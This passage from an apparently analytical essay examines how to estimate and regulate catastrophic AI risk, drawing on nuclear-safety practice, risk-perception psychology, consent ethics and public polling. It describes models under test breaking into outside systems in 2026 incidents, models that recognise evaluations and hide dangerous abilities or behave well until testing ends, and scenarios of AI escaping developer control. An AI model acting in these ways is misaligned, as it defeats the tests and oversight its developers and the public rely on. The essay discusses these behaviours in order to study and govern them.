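*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers often have only contested expert judgements to rely on. This is a good reason to take a 5% estimate seriously, but the estimate is still too imprecise to test against a limit.

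### Models of cyber and biological misuse

Estimates are more credible for misuse by criminals and terrorists, because analysts have records of cyberattacks and outbreaks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and includes AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated these effects from AI systems' scores on hacking tests, and a computer simulation combined the estimates. The method resembles a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), but it relies on judgments instead of component data.

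In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and on companies that make DNA to order. Most experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute reported that a model had already done so by April 2025.

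Results like these could help a regulator choose between safeguards, since the same experts compare the risk with and without each one. They are of little use for estimating the probability of extinction, which would require further steps that no past outbreak or cyberattack has included.

### What the 2026 incidents add

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several incidents that year in which models under test entered outside systems. A nuclear analyst would treat these incidents as near misses. HSE explained that analysts use past incidents to judge how far safety systems depend on one another, because a real failure may reveal a connection that designers overlooked. The AI incidents show that developers can't assume a test environment is isolated. They are also evidence that models can act outside the boundaries their developers intended.

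To turn this into a probability of extinction, an analyst would have to multiply the number of incidents per year by the chance that an incident leads to extinction. With ten incidents a year, the yearly risk is about 1% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction, and 1 in 100 million if the chance is one in a billion. The incidents help to estimate how many occur each year, but hardly help to estimate the chance that one leads to extinction. Ten incidents without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 26% per incident.

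HSE also warned in R2P2 that a small sample of accidents can mislead, and advised analysts to question whether old accident rates still apply when technology changes. AI models improve within months, so next year's incidents may involve systems with quite different abilities. For the same reason, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak reassurance. Shuttles had flown safely with damaged seals before the *Challenger* disaster, and managers took this as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

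### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a pump, a capable AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that AI companies are assessing systems that could subvert the assessment. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or behave well until the test is over. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause extinction.

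Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to 1.1%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to 5.8%. If all of them do, the chance stays at 10%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise the others.

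Researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, make tests more realistic, and monitor models in ordinary use. These methods only partly answer the objection that a model may hide its behaviour during tests, because a model that does so successfully looks the same as one with nothing to hide. The objection applies most strongly to the deliberate deception that would make an AI takeover possible. It matters less for misuse, where the question is often whether a model can give a criminal useful help, although a model could conceal that ability too.

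### Acting without a reliable probability

AI companies mostly avoid estimating probabilities by using capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Capabilities are easier to test than probabilities, but Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, so that others can criticise the estimates. Thresholds also need to be linked to harm. The biorisk study does this by estimating how much the danger rises once models match expert virologists, but its estimate still depends on expert judgement.

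HSE relies less on probability as uncertainty grows. Under R2P2, it applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. The uncertainty must also be too great for anyone to assess the outcomes with confidence. Regulators then construct credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one, and base their controls on them. For example, they might assume that a suspect chemical does cause cancer and regulate it strictly. Controls become stricter when regulators know less or the harm is harder to reverse. If the benefits can't justify the risk, R2P2 requires regulators to consider a ban.

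Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. A regulator who followed R2P2 might assume that a new model will try to escape its developer's control and require safeguards that would hold if it did. Reporting that tests had found nothing would not exempt the developer from this, because HSE doesn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, although it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing. Choosing the scenario is difficult, because a regulator who always assumed extinction would be back to banning anything that could conceivably cause it, while one who chose a less extreme scenario would again have to judge what is likely.

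Insurers usually price risk by multiplying how often losses occur by how large they are. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) identifies the lack of historical data as the core difficulty in doing this for AI. It proposes copying the US Treasury's terrorism exercise. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crashed into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run, so a version for AI would be cheap.

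Governments would learn from such an exercise how much damage a given AI disaster might do, and might find precautions they could take now, but they would not learn how likely the disaster is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, but an insurer who only has to estimate the losses from a scenario does not have to judge whether it is plausible.

Other proposals would make developers pay for the risk. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that AI companies insure one another, which would give each a financial reason to enforce safety standards on the rest. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats catastrophes separately. Trout (2024) would have the government insure developers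 against disasters at a price that reflects the risk, but accepts that governments could not pay for existential harm either. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax on the risk, and the government would still need an estimate of the probability to set the rate.

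## How feelings shape judgements of risk and benefit

When nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster, regulators and companies have to rely on judgement. Most claims about AI's benefits depend on judgement too. Weighing risks against benefits works only if people judge the two separately, and psychologists have found that they often don't. People who think a technology is dangerous also tend to think it is not much use.

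### Dangerous things are usually useful

This is odd, because risk and benefit should rise together, at least weakly, across everything people do. Few people will put up with an activity that kills people and brings nothing in return, so the dangerous activities that survive, such as driving, are mostly useful, while safe activities can survive whether or not they are useful.

The engineer Chauncey Starr found such a pattern in 1969. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying and hunting with estimates of their monetary value, and concluded that the risk a society accepts rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr assumed that people found the risks they lived with acceptable, much as HSE did later when it based its upper limits on existing jobs.

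In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. If anything, risk ratings fell as benefit ratings rose. Later surveys found a clearer inverse relationship. People tended to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit.

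In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that this inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was linked to how much a person liked the activity. People who liked it judged its risks to be low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. Psychologists call this liking or disliking "affect". *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a sense of "goodness" or "badness", whether or not the person is conscious of it. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits from one's overall feeling about it.

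### Two experiments and a replication

Alhakami and Slovic had shown only that liking was correlated with judgements of risk and benefit. People might have been weighing risks against benefits and reporting the net result when asked about either one. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested whether feelings caused this correlation.

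In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power. Half of them, chosen at random, had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock counting down on the screen, and the rest had no time limit. If people rely on feelings when they have no time to think, time pressure should strengthen the link between the two ratings.

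Time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. A correlation of −1 would mean that benefit ratings fell in a straight line as risk ratings rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Across different people's ratings of the same item, the average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and slightly positive without it. But the groups were small, and the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. Across each student's ratings of different items, the average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached significance.

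The other experiment is better evidence because it changed what people knew. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits, so a student who judged the two separately should have changed only the corresponding rating.

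Many students changed both their risk and benefit ratings. Among those who read that nuclear power was low in risk, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the correlation between the average shifts in the two ratings was −0.75. This correlation makes the effect look more dependable than it was, because averaging over some 50 people hides most of the variation between them. A text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts, in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%.

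Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. The correlation across the 12 combinations was −0.87 in the United States and −0.84 in Britain. The average changes on the 10-point scale show how large the effect was:

| What the text argued | Change in the rating it did not discuss |
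|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The last result contradicts the theory, which predicts that people who learn a technology is less useful will think it more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that learning a technology's benefits are small may not provoke much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

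### How Germans rate AI

A group at RWTH Aachen University has produced the largest body of work on this question for AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people, chosen to represent the German population, about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from making medical diagnoses to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of these scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Scenarios that people rated as riskier tended to get lower ratings for benefit, with a correlation of −0.52.

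A companion paper, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compared the same 1,100 people with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Ratings run from −100 to +100. The weights measure how much a person's overall opinion of AI changes with their perception of its risks or benefits.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
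| Average overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit, across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of risk in overall value | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit in overall value | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Benefits mattered more than risks to both groups, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for the experts. With these weights, a member of the public who came to see AI as 10 points riskier would need to see it as about 5 points more useful to keep the same overall opinion, while an expert would need to see it as about 3 points more useful. In this kind of trade-off, a large enough benefit can make up for any risk, whereas HSE's scheme sets an upper limit on risk.

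The weights of risk and benefit also depend on the method of analysis. When Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people, risk counted for nearly three-quarters as much as benefit. The answers are also getting old, as they date from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, cautions that quick ratings of imaginary scenarios capture immediate emotional reactions more than considered forecasts.

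### Telling people about AI's dangers

More recent experiments varied what people read or heard about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 815 Americans for their views before and after they read several articles. Most read neutral explanations of AI, and wording that made AI sound human had little effect on their views. The 97 who instead read about catastrophic risks came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

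Respondents' views on whether AI would match or replace human doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. A general dislike of AI could be expected to lower their opinion of its abilities, so this is weak evidence against the idea that one feeling shapes all their judgements of AI. But the questions mixed what AI could do with what people wanted it to do, so changes in opposite directions might have cancelled out.

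Two other attempts to change people's minds had very different results from each other. After a public talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The people least familiar with the subject moved the most. There was no comparison group, and people who go to a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to be conclusive.

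None of these studies repeated the crucial step in the Oregon experiment, which was to give people information about risk alone and then ask them separately about benefits. Researchers have shown that reading a text can change people's opinions of AI, but they have much less evidence that information about its dangers makes people doubt its benefits.

A large Chinese survey suggests that people can judge AI's risks and benefits separately. Interviewers visited 10,294 adults at home in 2024 and 2025, and *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) analyses the 6,617 who gave an opinion on every key question. On average they agreed that AI had considerable benefits (4.97 out of 7) and considerable risks (4.50). People inclined to trust automated technology saw slightly more of both, after allowing for their other beliefs about it. Those who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI (a correlation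 of 0.11). The paper calls this "vigilant trust", meaning that people can be open to a technology and still watch it closely.

The survey's method may explain part of the result. Respondents rated how far they agreed with a list of claims. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, which would raise their scores for risk, benefit and trust together. The analysis also excluded everyone who answered "do not know" to a key question, which removed more than a third of the sample, probably including many people who had never thought about AI. Still, the survey is a good reason not to assume that perceived risk and benefit are always inversely related. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, likewise measures benefits and risks on separate scales because they need not be opposites.

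### What the correlation proves

A negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings has at least three plausible causes. The same feeling may influence both ratings. Trust may also affect both, since someone who trusts AI companies may believe their claims about safety and usefulness. Finally, people may report an overall verdict whichever question they are asked, which is the explanation Finucane and colleagues were trying to rule out.

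A little algebra shows why the correlation alone can't identify the cause. Suppose that people's real views of AI's risk (R) and benefit (B) are unrelated and vary equally, but that each answer mixes in a fraction k of the other view:

reported risk = R − kB

reported benefit = B − kR

The correlation between the two answers is then −2k/(1 + k²). If k is 0.36, the correlation is −0.64, the figure for the German public. If k is 0.15, it is −0.29, almost exactly the figure for the experts. But a shared feeling or trust would also give −0.64 if it accounted for 64% of the variation in each of the public's ratings.

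The choice of scenarios also affects the correlation between perceived risk and benefit. "AI is misused by criminals" is clearly dangerous and useless, so a list with many such items produces a negative correlation even among people who judge every item correctly. And because each German participant rated only 15 scenarios, anyone who by chance got mostly harmful scenarios would have seemed to think AI both riskier and less useful.

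Giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits, as in Oregon, shows that changing one judgement can change the other. As Efendic and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that feeling links the two. A student who reads that reactors rarely break down could reasonably infer that they also supply electricity more reliably. Time pressure has a similar weakness, because a hurried person might fall back on any ready-made opinion, including one they reasoned out years before.

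Other designs could separate the explanations. Researchers could test for feeling by changing people's mood with something irrelevant, such as a sad film, and seeing whether their ratings of AI's risks and benefits both shifted. They could test for trust by attributing the same text to an AI company for some readers and to a university for others. They could also discourage overall verdicts by asking for quantities, such as how many people AI will kill and how many it will cure, instead of how "risky" or "beneficial" it is. Efendic and colleagues recorded the mood of their American participants and found a somewhat stronger link between risk and benefit in people in a more pleasant mood. They did not assign moods at random, so something else about cheerful people might explain the difference.

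The cause affects how to interpret people's answers. If people are giving an overall verdict, their answers are a fair guide to whether they want AI but a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is. If the cause is a feeling, their estimates of danger may be wrong without their knowing it. If the cause is trust, their estimates are only as reliable as the companies and officials they trust.

### Dread, small chances and large numbers

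Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues also asked what made a hazard seem risky. Two groups of characteristics explained most of the answers. People "dread" hazards that they didn't choose, can't control, and think could kill many people at once or harm future generations. They are also wary of hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high in both groups, although the public knew it killed few people in an average year. Losing control of AI would have nearly all of these characteristics.

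When people picture an outcome that stirs strong feelings, its probability has little effect on how they value it. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. To avoid a painful electric shock, students would pay $7 if the chance was 1% and only $10 if it was 99%.

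How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament of experts and superforecasters, also surveyed American college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Like many of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey, these graduates seem to have had no definite probability in mind.

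Feelings respond just as weakly to the number of victims, an effect researchers call scope insensitivity. In an American study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Something similar may have happened in the German survey. People rated how positive or negative each scenario would be if it came true. The public gave −43 to AI destroying humanity, −51 to AI supervising people's private lives and −66 to criminals misusing AI. Experts rated extinction more negatively, at −81, but still thought misuse by criminals was worse. The public even thought that AI making valuable works of art would be less useful (−38) than AI destroying humanity (−29). Different people rated each scenario, and some probably found extinction too far-fetched to answer carefully. Whatever the reason,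 a government can't use Brauner and colleagues' figures to work out how much worse the public thinks extinction would be than surveillance.

People can think about scale when prompted. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share rose to more than three-quarters among people told that humanity would otherwise have a long and extremely good future.

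### Whether Britons pay more to avoid dreaded deaths

Regulators might put a higher value on preventing the deaths that people dread more. British economists have tested whether people value preventing some deaths more than others by asking them to choose between safety programmes. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes reported that people valued preventing a death on the London Underground about 50% more than preventing one on the roads, mostly because passengers had so little control. People did not want to pay more per death to prevent accidents that killed many people at once.

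Even the 50% premium did not appear in later work. A study by Susan Chilton and colleagues for HSE and other departments, published in 2002, found that people valued preventing a death on the railways or in a fire about as highly as preventing one on the roads. The railway figure stayed close to the road figure in a survey after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people and led to calls for very expensive safety systems.

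One explanation is that people dread a train crash but also think it very unlikely to happen to them. In 2006 Chilton and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. They found that dread alone would make people pay more to avoid some kinds of death, but that in some cases the low chance of dying that way offset almost all of this effect. HSE made one exception in R2P2, where it valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure.

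This research gives little support to a large dread premium for AI. Doubling the value of each life would affect an ALARP calculation less than the disproportion factor does, which can be 10. But the surveys covered deaths in ordinary accidents, which leave society intact. Someone who would not pay extra to prevent a train crash might still pay a great deal to prevent the end of humanity, for reasons unrelated to how frightening such a death would be.

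### Whether governments should correct public fears

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in the early 2000s that governments should not simply act on public fears. Frightened people think about the worst outcome and forget how unlikely it is, a mistake he called "probability neglect". Politicians then spend money on dramatic dangers when spending it on more ordinary ones would save more lives. Fear can also cause deaths by changing how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

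Sunstein wanted trained officials, partly protected from waves of public alarm, to estimate risks and compare the costs and benefits of reducing them. He thought they should give fear some weight, because it is unpleasant and can stop people from doing useful things. But he preferred to answer unjustified fear with information and to base regulation on the facts.

Slovic replied that feelings often reflect values that such a calculation leaves out. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, which he co-wrote, distinguishes "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. He thinks people need both. Someone who dreads nuclear power may be objecting that they never agreed to live near a reactor, or that their grandchildren will have to look after the waste. Those objections are reasonable even if the expected number of deaths is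 small.

Slovic also argued that experts' own figures depend on values. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. An expert has to choose a measure, and a mine owner and a miner might reasonably prefer different ones. In 2006 Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues went further, arguing that people's views of risk express their ideas of a good society, so a government that lets experts overrule those views is taking sides in a political dispute. Sunstein answered that many fears are simply factual mistakes, and that a democracy should respond to people's informed values, not their errors.

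The two sides are partly talking about different judgements. Sunstein's case is strong for questions of fact, such as whether AI is likely to escape human control, because a person's dislike of AI companies is poor evidence about that. Slovic's case is strong for questions of value, such as whether extinction is worse than the deaths of 8 billion people, or whether a risk is worse because nobody consented to it.

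In practice it is hard to tell whether people fear a technology because they have the facts wrong or for some other reason. One useful check is to tell them the relevant facts and see whether they change their minds. Someone who is frightened of flying only because they think crashes are common should feel better once they see the figures. Someone who still objects to a reactor after accepting that it is safer than a coal plant probably has another reason, and a regulator ought to find out what it is. The check works less well for frontier AI, because experts disagree so widely about the probability of catastrophe that there is no agreed figure to give people. A government would need to know that probability before it could dismiss public fear of AI as probability neglect.

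### Enthusiasm can mislead too

A person who loves a technology can underestimate its dangers, although most writing on this subject treats fear as the problem. From the 1920s, shoe shops in America and Europe used X-ray machines to show customers how well their shoes fitted. The machines were popular and seemed modern, but they exposed children and shop assistants to radiation for decades with almost no benefit.

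In the experiment by Efendic and colleagues, people who read only about a technology's benefits came to think it less risky. If the same is true of AI, a prediction that it will cure most diseases would make it seem safer, although the prediction contains no information about safety. A company could then make people worry less about the risks without saying anything false about them.

AI experts are likely to make this mistake. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, experts expected more benefit and less risk than the public did, and gave risk less weight. Communications of the ACM reported that only 15% of AI experts in the United States told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, a far smaller share than among the public. People who find AI exciting are more likely to make a career of it, and many developers also stand to make a lot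 of money.

But the experts may simply know more. Their risk and benefit ratings were less than half as strongly correlated as the public's, which suggests that they judge risk and benefit more independently. Some prominent developers, such as Amodei, also rate both very high, which a general liking or disliking of AI can't explain.

A company or regulator could guard against the affect heuristic by having separate teams estimate the risks and the benefits of a new model. Each team would give its answer in numbers, such as expected deaths or patients cured, before seeing the other's. Giving the teams enough time would also help, since people seem to be worse at separating risks from benefits when they are hurried. The teams would still share a bias if all their members had joined the company because they were excited about AI, so at least some of the risk team should come from outside the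 company.

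## Who may accept the risk on other people's behalf

Estimating the risks and benefits of its models honestly does not give a company the right to risk other people's lives. In 1992, HSE said of nuclear power that "the people who have to bear the risks", and not experts alone, should judge whether a risk was tolerable, and that experts owed them the best possible technical advice.

HSE thought a country could settle disputes over whether to accept a risk only through public discussion, elected representatives and the law, so it left the final judgement on nuclear power to Parliament and the public. Individuals could not each decide for themselves, because once a society regulates a risk, the people who bear it no longer control it, and a decision may shift danger from one group to another or from the present to the future. People also disagree about how much the benefits matter, doubt what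 experts tell them, or have ethical objections.

### Where the nuclear answer stops fitting

This answer assumes that the people in danger elect the legislature that decides, that the legislature can refuse or later change its mind, and that most of the benefits go to the same population. British nuclear power roughly met these conditions, but British voters had no say over the French reactors that could have harmed southern England. HSE wrote that the risk from these reactors "exists and is accepted", although nobody had asked the British public to accept it. Britain did share in the benefits by buying some of the electricity.

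Nearly everyone is in the same position with frontier AI as British people living near French reactors. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, decide which models to build. The US Congress has more power over the leading developers than any other elected body, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. A farmer in Kenya can't vote in US elections but would also die in an AI extinction.

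Changing course may also be impossible. A parliament can close a reactor it regrets approving, but it could not reverse an extinction and might not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI. Legislatures are also slow. Six years passed between Layfield's request for published limits on nuclear risk and HSE's revised version of them, whereas Amodei's warning about more dangerous groups of AI agents covered only the following 6 to 12 months.

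Later generations cannot vote on AI risk in any country. HSE reported that the nuclear industry's policy had always been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today. That policy can be applied to buried waste, and it could be applied to a permanent seizure of power using AI, because later generations would have to live with both. It is harder to apply to extinction, because the people who would lose most would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong them.

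The gains are also likely to be uneven. An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* observed that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Medical advances can take a long time to spread. Effective combination treatment for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, and most Africans who needed it still did not have it ten years later.

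### Expected benefit

Many economists and some philosophers would justify imposing a risk if people gain more from it on average than they lose. But the average can be positive even if most people stand to lose more than they gain, as in this invented example. Suppose that releasing an AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once. Otherwise it leads to medicine that adds 20 years to the life of anyone who gets it. Everyone has 40 years left, so each person loses 4 years on average from the risk. Two billion people are certain to get the medicine, and the other 6 billion have a 10% chance of getting it.

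| | Average gain from medicine | Average loss from extinction | Net change in years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion people with certain access | 18 | 4 | +14 |
| 6 billion people with a 10% chance of access | 1.8 | 4 | −2.2 |
| Everyone | 5.85 | 4 | +1.85 |

The release passes the test for humanity as a whole, although three-quarters of humanity would be better off without it. A stricter version of the test requires an expected benefit for each person. The release would pass that version if everyone had at least a 22% chance of getting the medicine, or if the risk of extinction were 1% instead of 10%. Developers could therefore make the gamble fairer by sharing the benefits more widely or by reducing the danger.

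A framework that only weighs AI's benefits against its catastrophic risk still lets a developer impose that risk on people who would refuse it. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation's expected benefits outweigh its risks.

### Consent

Requiring everyone's actual consent would solve that problem, but it would also give each person a veto. If 99.9% of people agreed to a new AI system, 8 million would still refuse. The same rule would forbid driving or flying a plane over a town, since somebody put at risk would probably object.

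Using AI, or living in a society that permits it, is weak evidence of tacit consent to the risk. Paying for a chatbot is a poor sign of willingness to risk extinction, and people who never use AI face the same danger. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who dislikes the risk from AI has even less chance of escaping it.

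Other philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, for example if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor. This approach can include people who are not yet born. But the answer depends on how these hypothetical people choose. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their average prospects, which in the example means accepting the release and gaining 1.85 years. John Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst-off, which suggests refusing it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, so someone who would have agreed to a fair bet isn't bound by it if nobody offered it.

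### A fair system of taking risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test in 2003. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but thinks that enforcing it in every case would make social life impossible. In his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from a rule that lets everybody drive with care, so nobody has to consent to each passing car.

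Frontier AI currently does badly on this test. The Kenyan farmer imposes no comparable danger on the developers and has no say in their precautions and no assured share of what they produce. But Hansson does not require people to exchange identical risks, so a system that gave the farmer cheap medicine and some influence over safety rules might pass.

His test explains better than the other two why ordinary risks are acceptable without everyone's agreement, and why a good average isn't enough. It is also vaguer, because "fair" needs a definition and whether someone gains an advantage depends on the alternative. The farmer might be better off with a risky AI than with none, but worse off than with a safer one that arrived two years later. Extinction poses a further difficulty. In a system of many small risks, the unlucky can be compensated and the same people don't always lose, but if everyone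 dies, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation.

Supporters of rapid development can also object on grounds of fairness, because patients who die while governments delay a cure did not agree to the delay. Most people think the duty not to endanger others is stronger than the duty to benefit them, which favours waiting. But a government that bans AI also stops willing developers from helping willing patients, which goes beyond withholding a benefit. Allowing development and delaying it both impose something on people who object, so there has to be a fair procedure for choosing between them.

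### What people say they want

Recent polls suggest that Americans prefer caution. In May 2026, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

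Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Most (86%) supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, which counts against letting those leaders accept the risk for everyone.

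None of these answers gives a regulator a limit. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% might both be very concerned. Some surveys ask for probabilities, but on a scale too coarse to help. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction "in the next decade or two", using a slider that moved in steps of 1%. The smallest answer above zero equals a risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year, at least five times HSE's limit for a member of the public.

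An Australian survey of 933 people, reported in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, came closer to measuring what risk people would tolerate. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. A 1% risk spread over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, so if the catastrophe were extinction, these respondents would be refusing a risk at HSE's limit.

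They can't have been maximising their own life expectancy, because a person with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1% chance of extinction and gain almost 20 from AI's benefits. They may have been thinking of their descendants, or have doubted that anyone would deliver the benefits. Some may object to gambling with everyone's lives.

In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A simple count of lives also slightly favors this delay if AI would prevent half of all deaths. The deaths AI would have prevented in those ten years equal the expected deaths from 3.9 percentage points of extinction risk, slightly less than the 4.5 points the delay removes. Most respondents also supported delays of 50 years. For the same reduction in risk, a delay that long would lead to far more deaths among people now living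 than it prevented.

Noetel also found that 94% of respondents said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. He estimated that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that, or about 600,000 deaths a year on average. This is a yearly risk of 1 in 13,000 for each person on Earth, just within HSE's limit for individual risk. Few respondents can have had such figures in mind, so the 94% is better evidence that they want strict regulation than that they want any particular risk limit.

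### What experts say about who should decide

In 2024, GovAI, the OECD and Oxford researchers surveyed 166 experts on who should set thresholds for advanced AI (Schuett et al., 2025). The experts answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set the thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
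| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
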